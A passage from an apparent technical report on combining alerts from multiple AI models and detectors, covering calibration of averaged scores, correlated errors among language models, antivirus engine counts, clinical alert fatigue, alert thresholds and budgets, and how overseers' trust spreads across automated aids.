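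Averaging scores also introduces errors when one model has less information than the other. In the last section, one detector scored two groups of files at 40% and 2%, and another program gave every file 21%. Both were perfectly calibrated. Averaging their scores gives 30.5% for the first group and 11.5% for the second, each 9.5 points from the true rate.

The general proof for two models is short. Let *p* and *q* be their probabilities, *m* the average of the two, and *y* the outcome, 1 or 0. If *p* is calibrated, then the mean of *py* over all cases equals the mean of *p*², because the cases with probability *p* come true a share *p* of the time. The same holds for *q*, and it would have to hold for *m* if *m* were calibrated. Writing out the terms gives instead

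mean(*my*) − mean(*m*²) = mean((*p* − *q*)²) / 4

The right-hand side is positive unless the models always give the same probability, so outcomes rise more steeply than the average probability does. Broadly, events happen more often than the average implies when it is high, and less often when it is low.

The same quantity measures the benefit of averaging, so the disagreement that spoils the average's calibration also makes it more accurate than a typical member. The Brier score of *m* equals the mean of the two models' Brier scores minus mean((*p* − *q*)²)/4. For the pair above, the detector scores 0.130, the constant program scores 0.166, and *m* scores 0.139, which is better than the midpoint of their scores, 0.148, but worse than the detector alone.

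The theorem assumes calibrated models, but many real ones are overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, showed that linear pooling tends to spread forecasts out, which helps explain why it works well on forecasts that are too narrow. Averaging several overconfident models can therefore improve their calibration by accident. If a vendor later recalibrates each model, the averaged score may become underconfident.

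### When models make the same mistakes

The 83% for a double flag depends on the monitors' errors being independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what happens otherwise. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

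*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the rest comes from correlation. With false-alarm rates of 1% and 10%, independent errors would produce about 10 shared false alarms. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to 39, and the precision of alerts raised by both monitors falls from 83% to 55%. At 0.2 there are 69 shared false alarms and the precision is 41%, lower than the 45% for all of A's alerts. B's agreement is then slight evidence against A's alert, because B flags 70% of A's false alarms but only 60% of its true ones.

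Language models often have higher correlations than that. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of models and φ the average correlation:

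effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Adding more models with the same correlation can never make the panel worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and they were right on 90.9% of these. Nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, and shared difficulty could explain some of the overlap. When difficulty was measured in fine detail, it explained 13% to 34% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, depending on the dataset.

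Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any link. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so this problem may grow as models improve.

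Buying models from different vendors protects less against shared errors than it seems to. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, partly with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often both models are wrong depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation, so a more independent but less accurate partner may not help.

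In the worst case that Gorbett and colleagues found, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Half of the claims in such a test are false by design, so the figure would be lower on a dashboard where false claims are rare. A team can easily use the same design to check for shared mistakes without labelled cases, by giving both models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must have shared a mistake. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum count of shared mistakes.

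Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a large group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models in one test missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas an estimate from the pairwise correlations was 2.1%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but counting directly how often every model is wrong at once is still sound practice.

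### VirusTotal's count of engines

VirusTotal's count, such as 44 of 60 engines, gives every engine equal weight, although the engines differ in reliability and are not independent. VirusTotal's *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* explains that some engines guard the edge of a company network, where false positives are less visible and detection can be more aggressive. Some vendors also choose a different sensitivity for VirusTotal than for their ordinary customers. The company gives these as reasons not to use its results to rank antivirus products, and they are equally good reasons not to give every flag the same weight.

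*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) tracked 65 engines' daily verdicts on 14,423 files for over a year. The researchers also made their own malicious and harmless test files. Some of the harmless programs were obfuscated, meaning that a tool had scrambled their code. Legitimate companies sometimes do this to prevent copying. About a quarter of the engines flagged more than 70% of the obfuscated harmless programs, and another quarter flagged none.

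As a result, the right threshold for how many engines must flag a file before it is treated as malicious depends on the type of file. When the harmless files were ordinary programs, thresholds of 2 to 15 engines worked well. When the harmless files were obfuscated, precision reached 95% only at thresholds of about 45 to 55 engines, which caught only about half of the malware. The test files came from a few original programs, mostly ransomware, so these thresholds are not general rules, but they show that the same count, such as 20, can mean different things for different types of file.

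Engines also depend on one another. *MalDICT* (2023) identified 11 antivirus products that use BitDefender's engine to some degree, often alongside their own technology. Zhu and colleagues found six engines, BitDefender among them, whose verdicts matched almost exactly over time on about 98% of files. Eleven flags could therefore come largely from one engine's mistake and be weaker evidence than four flags from unrelated engines.

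Copying is another possible cause. VirusTotal shares results with its partner companies, which use them to improve their systems. However, *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2021) examined 25 million VirusTotal reports and disputed the common view that correlations come mainly from vendors copying market leaders. For someone reading the count, the overlap matters more than its cause. *ClarAVy* (2025), which combines engines' malware labels, handles the overlap by counting related products as one vote when they give the same label.

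Many users of the service apply simple rules. Of the 115 academic papers that Zhu and colleagues reviewed, 50 treated a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of Android apps, recommends a threshold of four engines, because a classifier trained on the resulting labels performed best. If the researchers tested each classifier against labels made with the same threshold as its training labels, the comparison would favour the labels that are easiest to predict, which may not be the most accurate.

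Still, a second vote helps. Under the one-flag rule, 42% of the files in Zhu and colleagues' main sample would have changed verdict at some point during the year, compared with only 3% under a threshold of two. That stability matters because a security team can't work with verdicts that change from one day to the next, though stable verdicts can be wrong.

### When a combination beats its best member

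Majority voting among independent models of similar quality can be much more accurate than any one of them. If three such models are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. An organisation could therefore reach almost 90% accuracy without building a better model.

Weak members can make a majority vote less accurate than its best member. If a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two others that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the better one when it is right. With two 80% models as partners, the majority is right 93% of the time. With two 75% models, the vote only matches the 90% model, and with two weaker than that, the 90% model is better alone.

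All of this assumes that the models' errors are independent. If the two 80% models are near-copies, they always vote together and outvote the 90% model. The panel's accuracy is then 80%, ten points below its best member's, and the display would show a majority every time.

Voting among language models has mostly failed to beat the best single model. In the study of Colombian law, the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote often didn't select the correct answer. Kohli's nine-model panel roughly tied with its best member on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and scored 6.5 and 2.5 points lower on two others.

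Chen's results show why choosing cleverly among models doesn't easily recover the difference. A system that picks one model's answer can't be right when every model is wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the share of questions that every model misses. On a mix of fairly easy benchmarks, that ceiling was 96.7% for 15 models, and the best single model scored 92.3%. Chen then tried four routers, which are programs that choose a model for each question based on its text. The best router scored 90.6% on held-out questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model, a gap that could easily be chance. The questions contained little information about which model would be right.

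But the best single model is a demanding comparison, because a team has to know which model that is. The nine models in Kohli's main test had an average accuracy of 67.5%, so the panel's 72.0% was a clear improvement on a model chosen at random. The best model was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, so a team without local records could easily have chosen the wrong one.

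Combining also makes more sense when the combined tools detect different things. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) found in simulations that using several antivirus scanners substantially improved detection, and that three to seven scanners worked best. Chen found that when quality was equal, a mixed group of models did better than repeated answers from a single model. A team adding a model to its dashboard should therefore look for one that is about as accurate as the others but fails on different cases.

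### Recalibration, weights and separate records

The simplest way to correct an averaged score is to recalibrate it after pooling. Ranjan and Gneiting's method passes the average through the cumulative beta distribution, a flexible curve whose two parameters the team fits to past outcomes. When the parameters are equal and above 1, the curve raises averages above 50% and lowers those below 50% (*Forecast combinations*, 2022). For the two detectors that each gave 80% or 20%, setting both parameters to 3 changes an average of 80% to 94% and an average of 20% to 6%, almost exactly the true rates. A curve fitted once will become outdated as models and cases change, and *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) proposes one that changes over time.

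Recalibration can't recover information lost in averaging. An average of 50% might come from two models at 50%, or from a strong model at 90% and a weak one at 10%, and any correction based on the average alone adjusts both cases the same way. Recalibration also wouldn't change the pool at the start of this section, because answers it rates at 70% are already right 70% of the time.

One response is to use the disagreement between models as a separate signal. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues trained a small network to predict when a group of medical-image classifiers was wrong, so that doubtful cases could go to a doctor. Their measure of error on the accepted cases, averaged over twelve datasets, was 68% lower than with an ordinary confidence threshold. The network's inputs were the group's confidence and its disagreement, but the formula for disagreement uses only the averaged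 prediction. It would therefore give the same value for two models at 50% as for one at 90% and one at 10%, so the improvement doesn't show how much a true measure of disagreement would add.

Weighting each model's vote by its track record takes reliability into account before the votes are combined and that information is lost. For a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely, the best weight for an independent model's vote is the logarithm of its odds of being right. A model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20, while one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Two 60% models have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can no longer outvote the 90% model. If a model's false alarms and misses differ in frequency, as they do for the two monitors, it needs separate weights for a flag and for silence, each the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.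 A flag from A adds 4.4 to the logarithm of the odds, and silence from A subtracts 1.6. A flag from B adds 1.8, and silence from B subtracts 0.8.

The UK government's *Combining Forecasts* describes a system that gave every forecast equal weight, and says that weighting by past performance is preferable but needs enough past forecasts to compare with results. Weighting can reduce a weak model's influence, but it can't make correlated errors independent. Kohli tried accuracy-weighted voting and a more elaborate statistical method on a panel of nine models. Even with access to the correct answers, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

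According to Gneiting and Ranjan, a team would ideally combine the information behind the forecasts and make one new forecast from it. They quote earlier researchers who thought this would almost always be impossible, partly because companies keep their data confidential. A dashboard that merges vendors' products usually has only the products' outputs.

Calibrating each model separately fixes the problem in this section's opening example. A's 70% becomes 90%, B's becomes 50%, and reviewers can see which answers need checking. The same logic applies to groups of cases within one model. The National Academies' workshop summary *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) reports the computer scientist Aaron Roth's warning that a guarantee of 95% average accuracy can hide a group with 0% accuracy, if the group makes up less than 5% of cases. On a dashboard, a model that produces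 4% of the outputs could be wrong every time without breaking such a guarantee.

Roth suggested calibrating separately for each group and described an algorithm that handles overlapping groups, such as "scans from the night shift" and "patients over 80". But separate calibration needs many labelled cases. Measuring one precision to within 10 points takes 95 labelled alerts, so for ten models and five types of case, which make 50 combinations, the team would need 4,750 labels. Most teams will have to start with one record per model and split it only where a model handles many cases or a mistake would be serious.

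## Setting alerts when the models differ in precision

Once a team knows each model's precision, it has to decide how many of that model's alerts to show. A team that wants to miss nothing will favor low thresholds. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, the alarms then usually sound at the slightest deviation, most of them are false, and operators respond late or not at all. In hospitals, this decline in attention and response after many low-value alerts is commonly called alert fatigue.

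### Overload or desensitisation

Alert fatigue has two main explanations, which call for different remedies. The overload explanation is that people receive more alerts than they have time to sort into useful and useless, so the remedy is to remove the useless ones. According to the desensitisation explanation, people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it, so the remedy is to retire old alerts or change how they look.

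*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both on three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt to give a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. There were too many alerts to judge one by one, so the researchers treated repeats as a sign of low value. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it about the same patient that year.

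The overload explanation predicts that clinicians who get more alerts, and more repeats, will accept a smaller share of them. This was true for reminders. Clinicians who averaged one more reminder per visit accepted them at a 30% lower rate, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats went with a 10% lower rate. The number of patients and visits made no difference. A typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted 19% of them, or 0.62 per visit. With one more reminder per visit and a 30% lower rate, the clinician would accept 0.57 per visit, so the extra reminder would not increase the number accepted.

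If desensitisation were the explanation, clinicians would accept a new reminder often at first and then less often. Only one of the six new reminders with enough data to test showed this pattern. It was for flu vaccines, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six is a small sample, though, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own study also compared clinicians without changing anyone's alerts, so those with the most reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less appropriate.

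Doctors' accounts give desensitisation more weight. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. Several described clicking through familiar alerts automatically, and one said that any colour or typeface loses its effect after appearing twenty times in a day. The doctors minded alerts that were repetitive or irrelevant, or that arrived several at a time, but rarely minded volume alone.

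Doctors dismissed some alerts quickly because they recognised them at a glance and had already thought about them, not because they were fatigued. Counting overrides (alerts that someone dismisses without following) can therefore exaggerate fatigue, so a team should also interview its overseers. As far as the researchers knew, none of these doctors' alerts came from AI models.

### The early-warning score at Duke

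The National Early Warning Score adds up points for abnormal vital signs to identify patients who are getting worse. *Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert* (Bedoya et al., 2019) studied two hospitals in the Duke system in North Carolina that built the score into their electronic records. It compared 42,402 patients from before the change with 42,920 from the year after. The software sent nurses 175,357 advisories, or about 480 a day. A serious event followed within 12 hours of 7.4% of advisories at the community hospital and 2.2% at the academic one.

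Nurses ignored 86% of the advisories, and some patients set off more than 100 in a day, according to Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. The software made this worse by firing an advisory again for the same patient when a nurse ignored it, according to Bedoya's team, quoted by Lee, Shah and colleagues (2020) in *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*. The repeats may also have distorted the precision figures, because a stable patient with 100 advisories counts as 100 errors.

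The rate of intensive-care transfer or death did not change detectably. The adjusted hazard ratio (1 means no difference) was 0.94 (0.84 to 1.05) at the academic hospital and 0.90 (0.77 to 1.05) at the community hospital, so a modest benefit remains possible. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration* reports that adverse events fell from 6.06% to 5.51% after another hospital introduced an electronic version of the score. But *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* notes that systematic reviews and randomised trials have found no clear benefit from early warning scores.

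### What false alarms do to the quiet periods

False alarms can affect how people behave even when no alarm is sounding. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which he uses narrowly to mean taking no extra precautions when none does. Logically, compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of cases without an alert that really have no problem. By that logic, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

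Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. Each student followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials, giving it a precision of 56%. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

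Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone alarm answered true alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students with no alarm took in the same kind of trial.

False alarms reduced reliance too. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so the students could safely ignore the gauge when it was silent. But they followed the target less accurately in quiet periods than students with the perfect alarm did, which suggests they kept checking the gauge anyway. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had earlier seen a similar shift of attention towards the gauges when they recorded pilots' eye movements for *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*.

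Each faulty alarm in that experiment made only one kind of error. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning*, gave 60 students aids that made both kinds. The students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". They used the green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time but ignored them when red cues were right only 75% of the time, although green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups. Varying the accuracy of green cues had no detectable effect on compliance with red ones.

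The students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so the greater visibility of false alarms can't easily explain the difference. The journal version, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014), reports the same pattern in response times, though not in the students' ratings of their own confidence.

Problems were present in half of all trials in both experiments, and precision never fell below 56%, so it's hard to know how far the results carry over to a ward where 2% of alerts are right. Results from driving research are also less consistent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were reliable. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a study in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in precision.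 If a team raises thresholds to remove false alarms, the added misses can therefore make overseers less confident that no alert means no problem.

### How a noisy model can cost a better one its responses

An overseer who can't see which model raised an alert can only respond to the queue as a whole. In the earlier example of two monitors, 11% of the alerts in the merged queue were correct, compared with 45% of monitor A's alerts. People tend to respond to alerts about as often as the alerts are correct, a habit psychologists call probability matching. An overseer who did this would respond to only about 11% of monitor A's alerts.

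Adding monitor B can therefore leave an organisation worse off. Monitor A finds 80 of the 100 problems, and the two monitors together find 92. If staff check 90% of the cases that A flags, they catch 72 problems. Adding B raises the number of flagged cases from 179 to 1,171, and staff would have to check 78% of them to catch the same 72 problems. If the response rate falls by more than 13%, from 90% to below 78%, staff catch fewer problems than they would with A alone. In Ancker's data, one extra reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the response rate.

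Clinical studies support parts of this argument. Ancker and colleagues cite a review of patient charts in which experts judged which drug-interaction warnings clinicians had wrongly overridden. The only factor linked to wrong overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time.

Their own data, however, suggest that poor alerts don't always make clinicians less likely to accept better ones. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, yet those who received more of them accepted more reminders. After statistical adjustment, each additional drug alert per visit was associated with a 91% higher acceptance rate for reminders. The researchers suggest that patients taking many drugs may account for this. Clinicians may also have found it easy to tell the two apart, because drug alerts appeared during prescribing and reminders usually appeared when the clinician opened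 the record.

The Australian interviews fit that reading. Most of the doctors linked their fatigue to particular types of alert, though some had become suspicious of alerts in general. One said that allergy and interaction warnings often looked the same and took longer to tell apart. None of these clinical studies changed one model's precision and measured the response to another model's alerts. The claim that a noisy model on a hospital dashboard makes staff respond less to a better model's alerts is therefore an inference, and it is most plausible where the alerts look alike. The next section covers experiments on how distrust spreads between automated aids.

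### Silent running

A team can measure a new model's local precision by running it silently before staff have to deal with its false alarms. The software logs each alert without showing it to staff, and a reviewer later checks what happened to the patient. Because no one acts on the alerts, they don't lead to treatment that would change the outcomes being checked.

At Duke, the same score was more than three times as precise at one hospital as at the other, and refitting the score to each hospital's data improved it. The hospitals could have learned both during a silent period, before nurses saw any advisories. Measuring a precision of 2.2% to within one percentage point takes about 830 independent alerts. At 480 alerts a day, the hospitals would soon have had enough, even after discarding repeats.

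Lee and colleagues' review of 44 deployments indirectly supports local checks. Among the deployments that measured patient outcomes, outcomes improved in 16 of the 19 that used a model the hospital had built or adapted, and in 6 of the 13 that used a model as supplied. Most of the studies were observational, and hospitals that can build their own models may also be better at introducing them.

If a model with a precision of 45% runs silently until it has logged 95 alerts, about 43 real cases will pass without a warning. Staff would notice some of these patients unaided, but probably not all. A team can reject a poor model early, because if none of the first 20 independent alerts is right, the true precision is very likely below 14%. For dangerous conditions, a clinician who doesn't work on the ward could read the silent alerts each day and phone the ward about any that look real. This makes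 the record less clean, but it is worth doing when patients could die.

### Thresholds and alert budgets

If a model produces a score, the team can choose how many alerts to receive. Suppose monitor B can run at three thresholds on the same 10,000 cases.

| Threshold | Problems caught | Problems missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 70 | 50 | 38% |
| Middle | 45 | 55 | 297 | 13% |
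| Low | 60 | 40 | 990 | 6% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 15 real problems and 247 false alarms, so about 6% of the added alerts are right. Moving to the low threshold adds another 15 problems and 693 false alarms, so only 2% of those alerts are right. If catching one problem is worth 30 checks, an alert is worth checking when its chance of being right is above 1 in 30, or 3.3%. The team should then choose the middle threshold. If it had looked only at overall precision, it would have wrongly accepted the low threshold, which has an overall precision of 6%.

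A team gets the most from its time when the weakest alerts it accepts from each model are about equally worth checking, given how serious each problem is. If the weakest alerts from monitor A are right 20% of the time and the weakest from monitor B are right 2% of the time, moving 100 checks from B's weakest alerts to more of A's would find about 18 more problems, as long as A has enough additional alerts of that quality.

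With an alert budget, the team decides how many alerts a person should receive from each model in a shift or a month, and sets each model's threshold to match. Separate budgets prevent one noisy model from using up the time staff have for all of them.

COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, is the most encouraging example of a low alert rate. It sent 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, and Amusa and colleagues report that nurses promptly acknowledged nearly all of them and usually accepted them. In-hospital deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%. The evaluation compared 705 days before the launch with 145 days after it, so other changes in care may have contributed. It also can't separate the benefit of sending few alerts from that of having a good model.

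An alert budget misses every real case below the threshold, and it misses more of them when a problem becomes more common. Amusa and colleagues list a study of sepsis alerts in which the alert rate rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic and the model was temporarily out of use. A fixed cap would have discarded alerts when more patients might have needed them. It is safer to let the extra alerts through and review the threshold when alerts exceed the budget.

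### Suppressing repeats

In Ancker's data, repeats made up 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 87.9% of its repeats for the same patient. Suppressing those repeats would have removed a lot of clutter, but also the 12.1% that clinicians accepted. For drug alerts the override rate was 99.9%, so suppression would have removed about one accepted alert for every thousand repeats. The data don't show how many of the accepted repeats would have mattered to a patient.

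Some before-and-after evidence supports removing unhelpful alerts more generally. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, after which the pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. That drop may be partly arithmetic rather than a change in behaviour. If a hospital removes half of its alerts, and pharmacists had been overriding all of the removed ones, the accepted share doubles from 7% to 14% even though nobody acts differently. A better test is whether staff respond to the remaining alerts more often than before.

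For a score that updates all day, the team can set a lock-out. After one alert, the model raises no more about that patient for, say, 12 hours, unless the score rises by a set amount. A stable patient who now sets off 100 alerts a day would set off two. This puts patients at risk if they get worse too slowly to trigger the exception or if nobody read their first alert. An unanswered first alert should therefore go to a second person before the lock-out begins.

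Each model needs its own lock-out. A second alert from the same model on nearly the same data is weak evidence, but a lock-out for the whole patient would also hide a first alert from a different model, which may be strong evidence.

### Tiers and separate channels

A model's tier determines how much its alerts may interrupt. The team might let a model with high local precision page someone, put a less precise model's alerts on a worklist, and show the least precise model's alerts only as a mark in the patient's record. In Lee and colleagues' review, papers discussed alert fatigue for 11 of the 18 deployments with interruptive alerts, but for only 3 of the 22 with passive displays. Counting these papers is a rough substitute for measuring fatigue.

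People also overlook passive displays more easily. In one randomised trial from the same review, doctors seldom used a stroke-related tool, and the researchers gave its non-interruptive display as one reason. Suppose staff answer every page from monitor A but read only a quarter of the worklist cases that B alone flagged. They would find 80 problems from A and 3 of the 12 that only B caught. That makes 83 problems instead of the 92 they would find by checking everything, with 744 fewer checks.

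Precision alone shouldn't decide an alert's tier. A 5% chance of internal bleeding is a better reason to interrupt a doctor than a 50% chance of a missing form. Some doctors in Newton and colleagues' study judged an alert's importance by how easily they could dismiss it. Having to give a reason for an override made them at least skim the text, so a team could reserve that requirement for its top tier.

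A separate channel sends a model's alerts to people whose job includes screening them. Duke did this with Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model that lists high-risk patients on a dashboard for rapid response nurses. Amusa and colleagues report that Duke's compliance with a three-hour standard for sepsis treatment doubled after the launch in November 2018. Clinicians had helped design the system and Duke had trained its staff, so the separate channel may explain only part of the improvement. Patient Safety Solutions describes another arrangement, in which 20 critical-care nurses monitored deterioration alerts around the clock and briefly reviewed each patient's record before phoning the ward.

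Screening takes skilled staff, and screeners make mistakes. If they wrongly reject one true alert in ten, a model that catches 60% of problems catches only 54% after screening. A channel also needs a named person on each shift. The Australian doctors gave low priority to alerts sent to a whole team, because each doctor could assume that a colleague would respond.

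## Predicting how overseers will trust a mixed set of models

Separate thresholds and tiers achieve little if the people who read the alerts trust every model equally. Psychologists distinguish component-specific trust, in which a person trusts each automated aid according to its own record, from system-wide trust, in which the person trusts all the aids as a single unit. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses confidence only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses confidence in the car's other automated functions.

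When a dashboard hides which model produced a signal, overseers can only form one level of trust for the whole system. In most of the experiments below, participants could tell the aids apart but often still blended their trust across them.

### From two gauges to eight

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people followed a moving target, as if flying a drone, while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had its own automated aid, whose advice participants could accept or ignore. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) summarises the journal version and reports that the aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. Participants combined their experience of both aids into one perceived reliability for the whole system, so they trusted a perfect aid less when it was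 paired with a weak one.

With only two gauges, the weak aid made up half the system, and the tracking task may have left people too busy to keep track of each aid's record separately. According to Rice and colleagues, Rice and Geels dropped the tracking task in the next experiment and used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid that missed faults instead of raising false alarms. Participants still trusted the perfect aids less, so a heavy workload can't be the whole explanation.

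In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were right either 70% or 100% of the time. They tested whether information about the aids and feedback on their performance helped people. Both improved performance overall, but how often participants agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

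*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) raised the number of gauges to eight, each with its own aid. The first gauge's aid was 70% reliable, making either false alarms or misses, and the other seven were perfect. Both kinds of error reduced people's dependence on the perfect aids, but false alarms reduced it more. They made people less willing both to act on the other aids' alerts and to relax when those aids were silent.

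None of the clinical studies in the last section changed one model's precision and measured the response to another's alerts. The eight-gauge task partly fills this gap, since false alarms from one aid reduced participants' response to better aids even though each aid had its own gauge. But the weak aid was right 70% of the time, far more often than many hospital alerts, and the other aids were perfect, which no real model is. A ward nurse might distinguish a model with 2% precision from one with 45% more easily than these participants distinguished 70% from 100%.

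### Oxygen masks and a rental car

Rice and colleagues then asked whether distrust spreads between devices that have little to do with each other. They recruited 94 people online in the United States. One group imagined a four-hour flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that the automation had failed. The other group imagined the same flight without the incident. Everyone rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seat's video screen, on a scale from −3 to +3. The group that imagined the failure had less trust in both the masks and the devices that had not failed.

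In a second study, 120 people imagined driving a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. They rated the light, the cruise control, the backup camera, the power steering and the antilock brakes, and distrust again spread beyond the faulty part. But in both studies, trust dropped significantly more for some devices than for others, so system-wide trust is better understood as a matter of degree.

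The researchers also looked for traits that predicted who would generalise most. Age, gender, income and familiarity with automation did not. The only predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail, which explained 21% of the variation in the first study and 18% in the second. The researchers tested a dozen or so traits on only about 50 or 60 people at a time, which makes chance findings likely, but they found the same predictor in both studies. If the cause is partly emotional, an overseer may know each model's precision and still feel wary of all of them after one performs badly for a night.

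These participants reported their feelings about imaginary events, and their distrust may have been sensible. A rental car with a faulty fuel light may have been poorly maintained, which is a reason to worry about the brakes. A mistake by one AI model is also some evidence against a second model built on the same engine or trained on the same data. Spillover is an error only when people distrust the second model more than its connection to the first justifies. The gauge experiments are stronger evidence of error, because participants had a separate record for each aid and could have used it.

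### Too little trust in one model and too much in another

Suppose one aid is right 70% of the time and all the others are always right. An overseer who trusts every aid at the average level will trust the first aid too much and the others too little.

| Number of aids | Trust in every aid | Good aids underrated by | Weak aid overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
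| 8 | 96.25% | 3.75 points | 26.25 points |

With more good aids in the system, each good aid loses less trust, but the weak one gains more unearned trust. On a dashboard with many models, the greater danger may therefore be a weak model that overseers trust because the others are good. Real people probably don't average so evenly. If they give visible failures more weight than successes, the good aids lose more trust than the table shows and the weak one gains less.

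The second error wastes checking time, as in the earlier example of pooling models A and B. If each of the eight aids produces 100 outputs, an overseer who spreads 100 checks evenly across the aids will find only about four of the weak aid's 30 mistakes.

In their summary of the gauge experiments, Rice and colleagues describe only the loss of trust in good aids. Keller and Rice found that people assign a single level of trust to the whole system, which implies that they also trust the weak aid too much, but researchers have studied this effect less directly. The clearest evidence that people trust a weak adviser too much comes from more recent experiments with AI.

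### Thirteen fighter pilots

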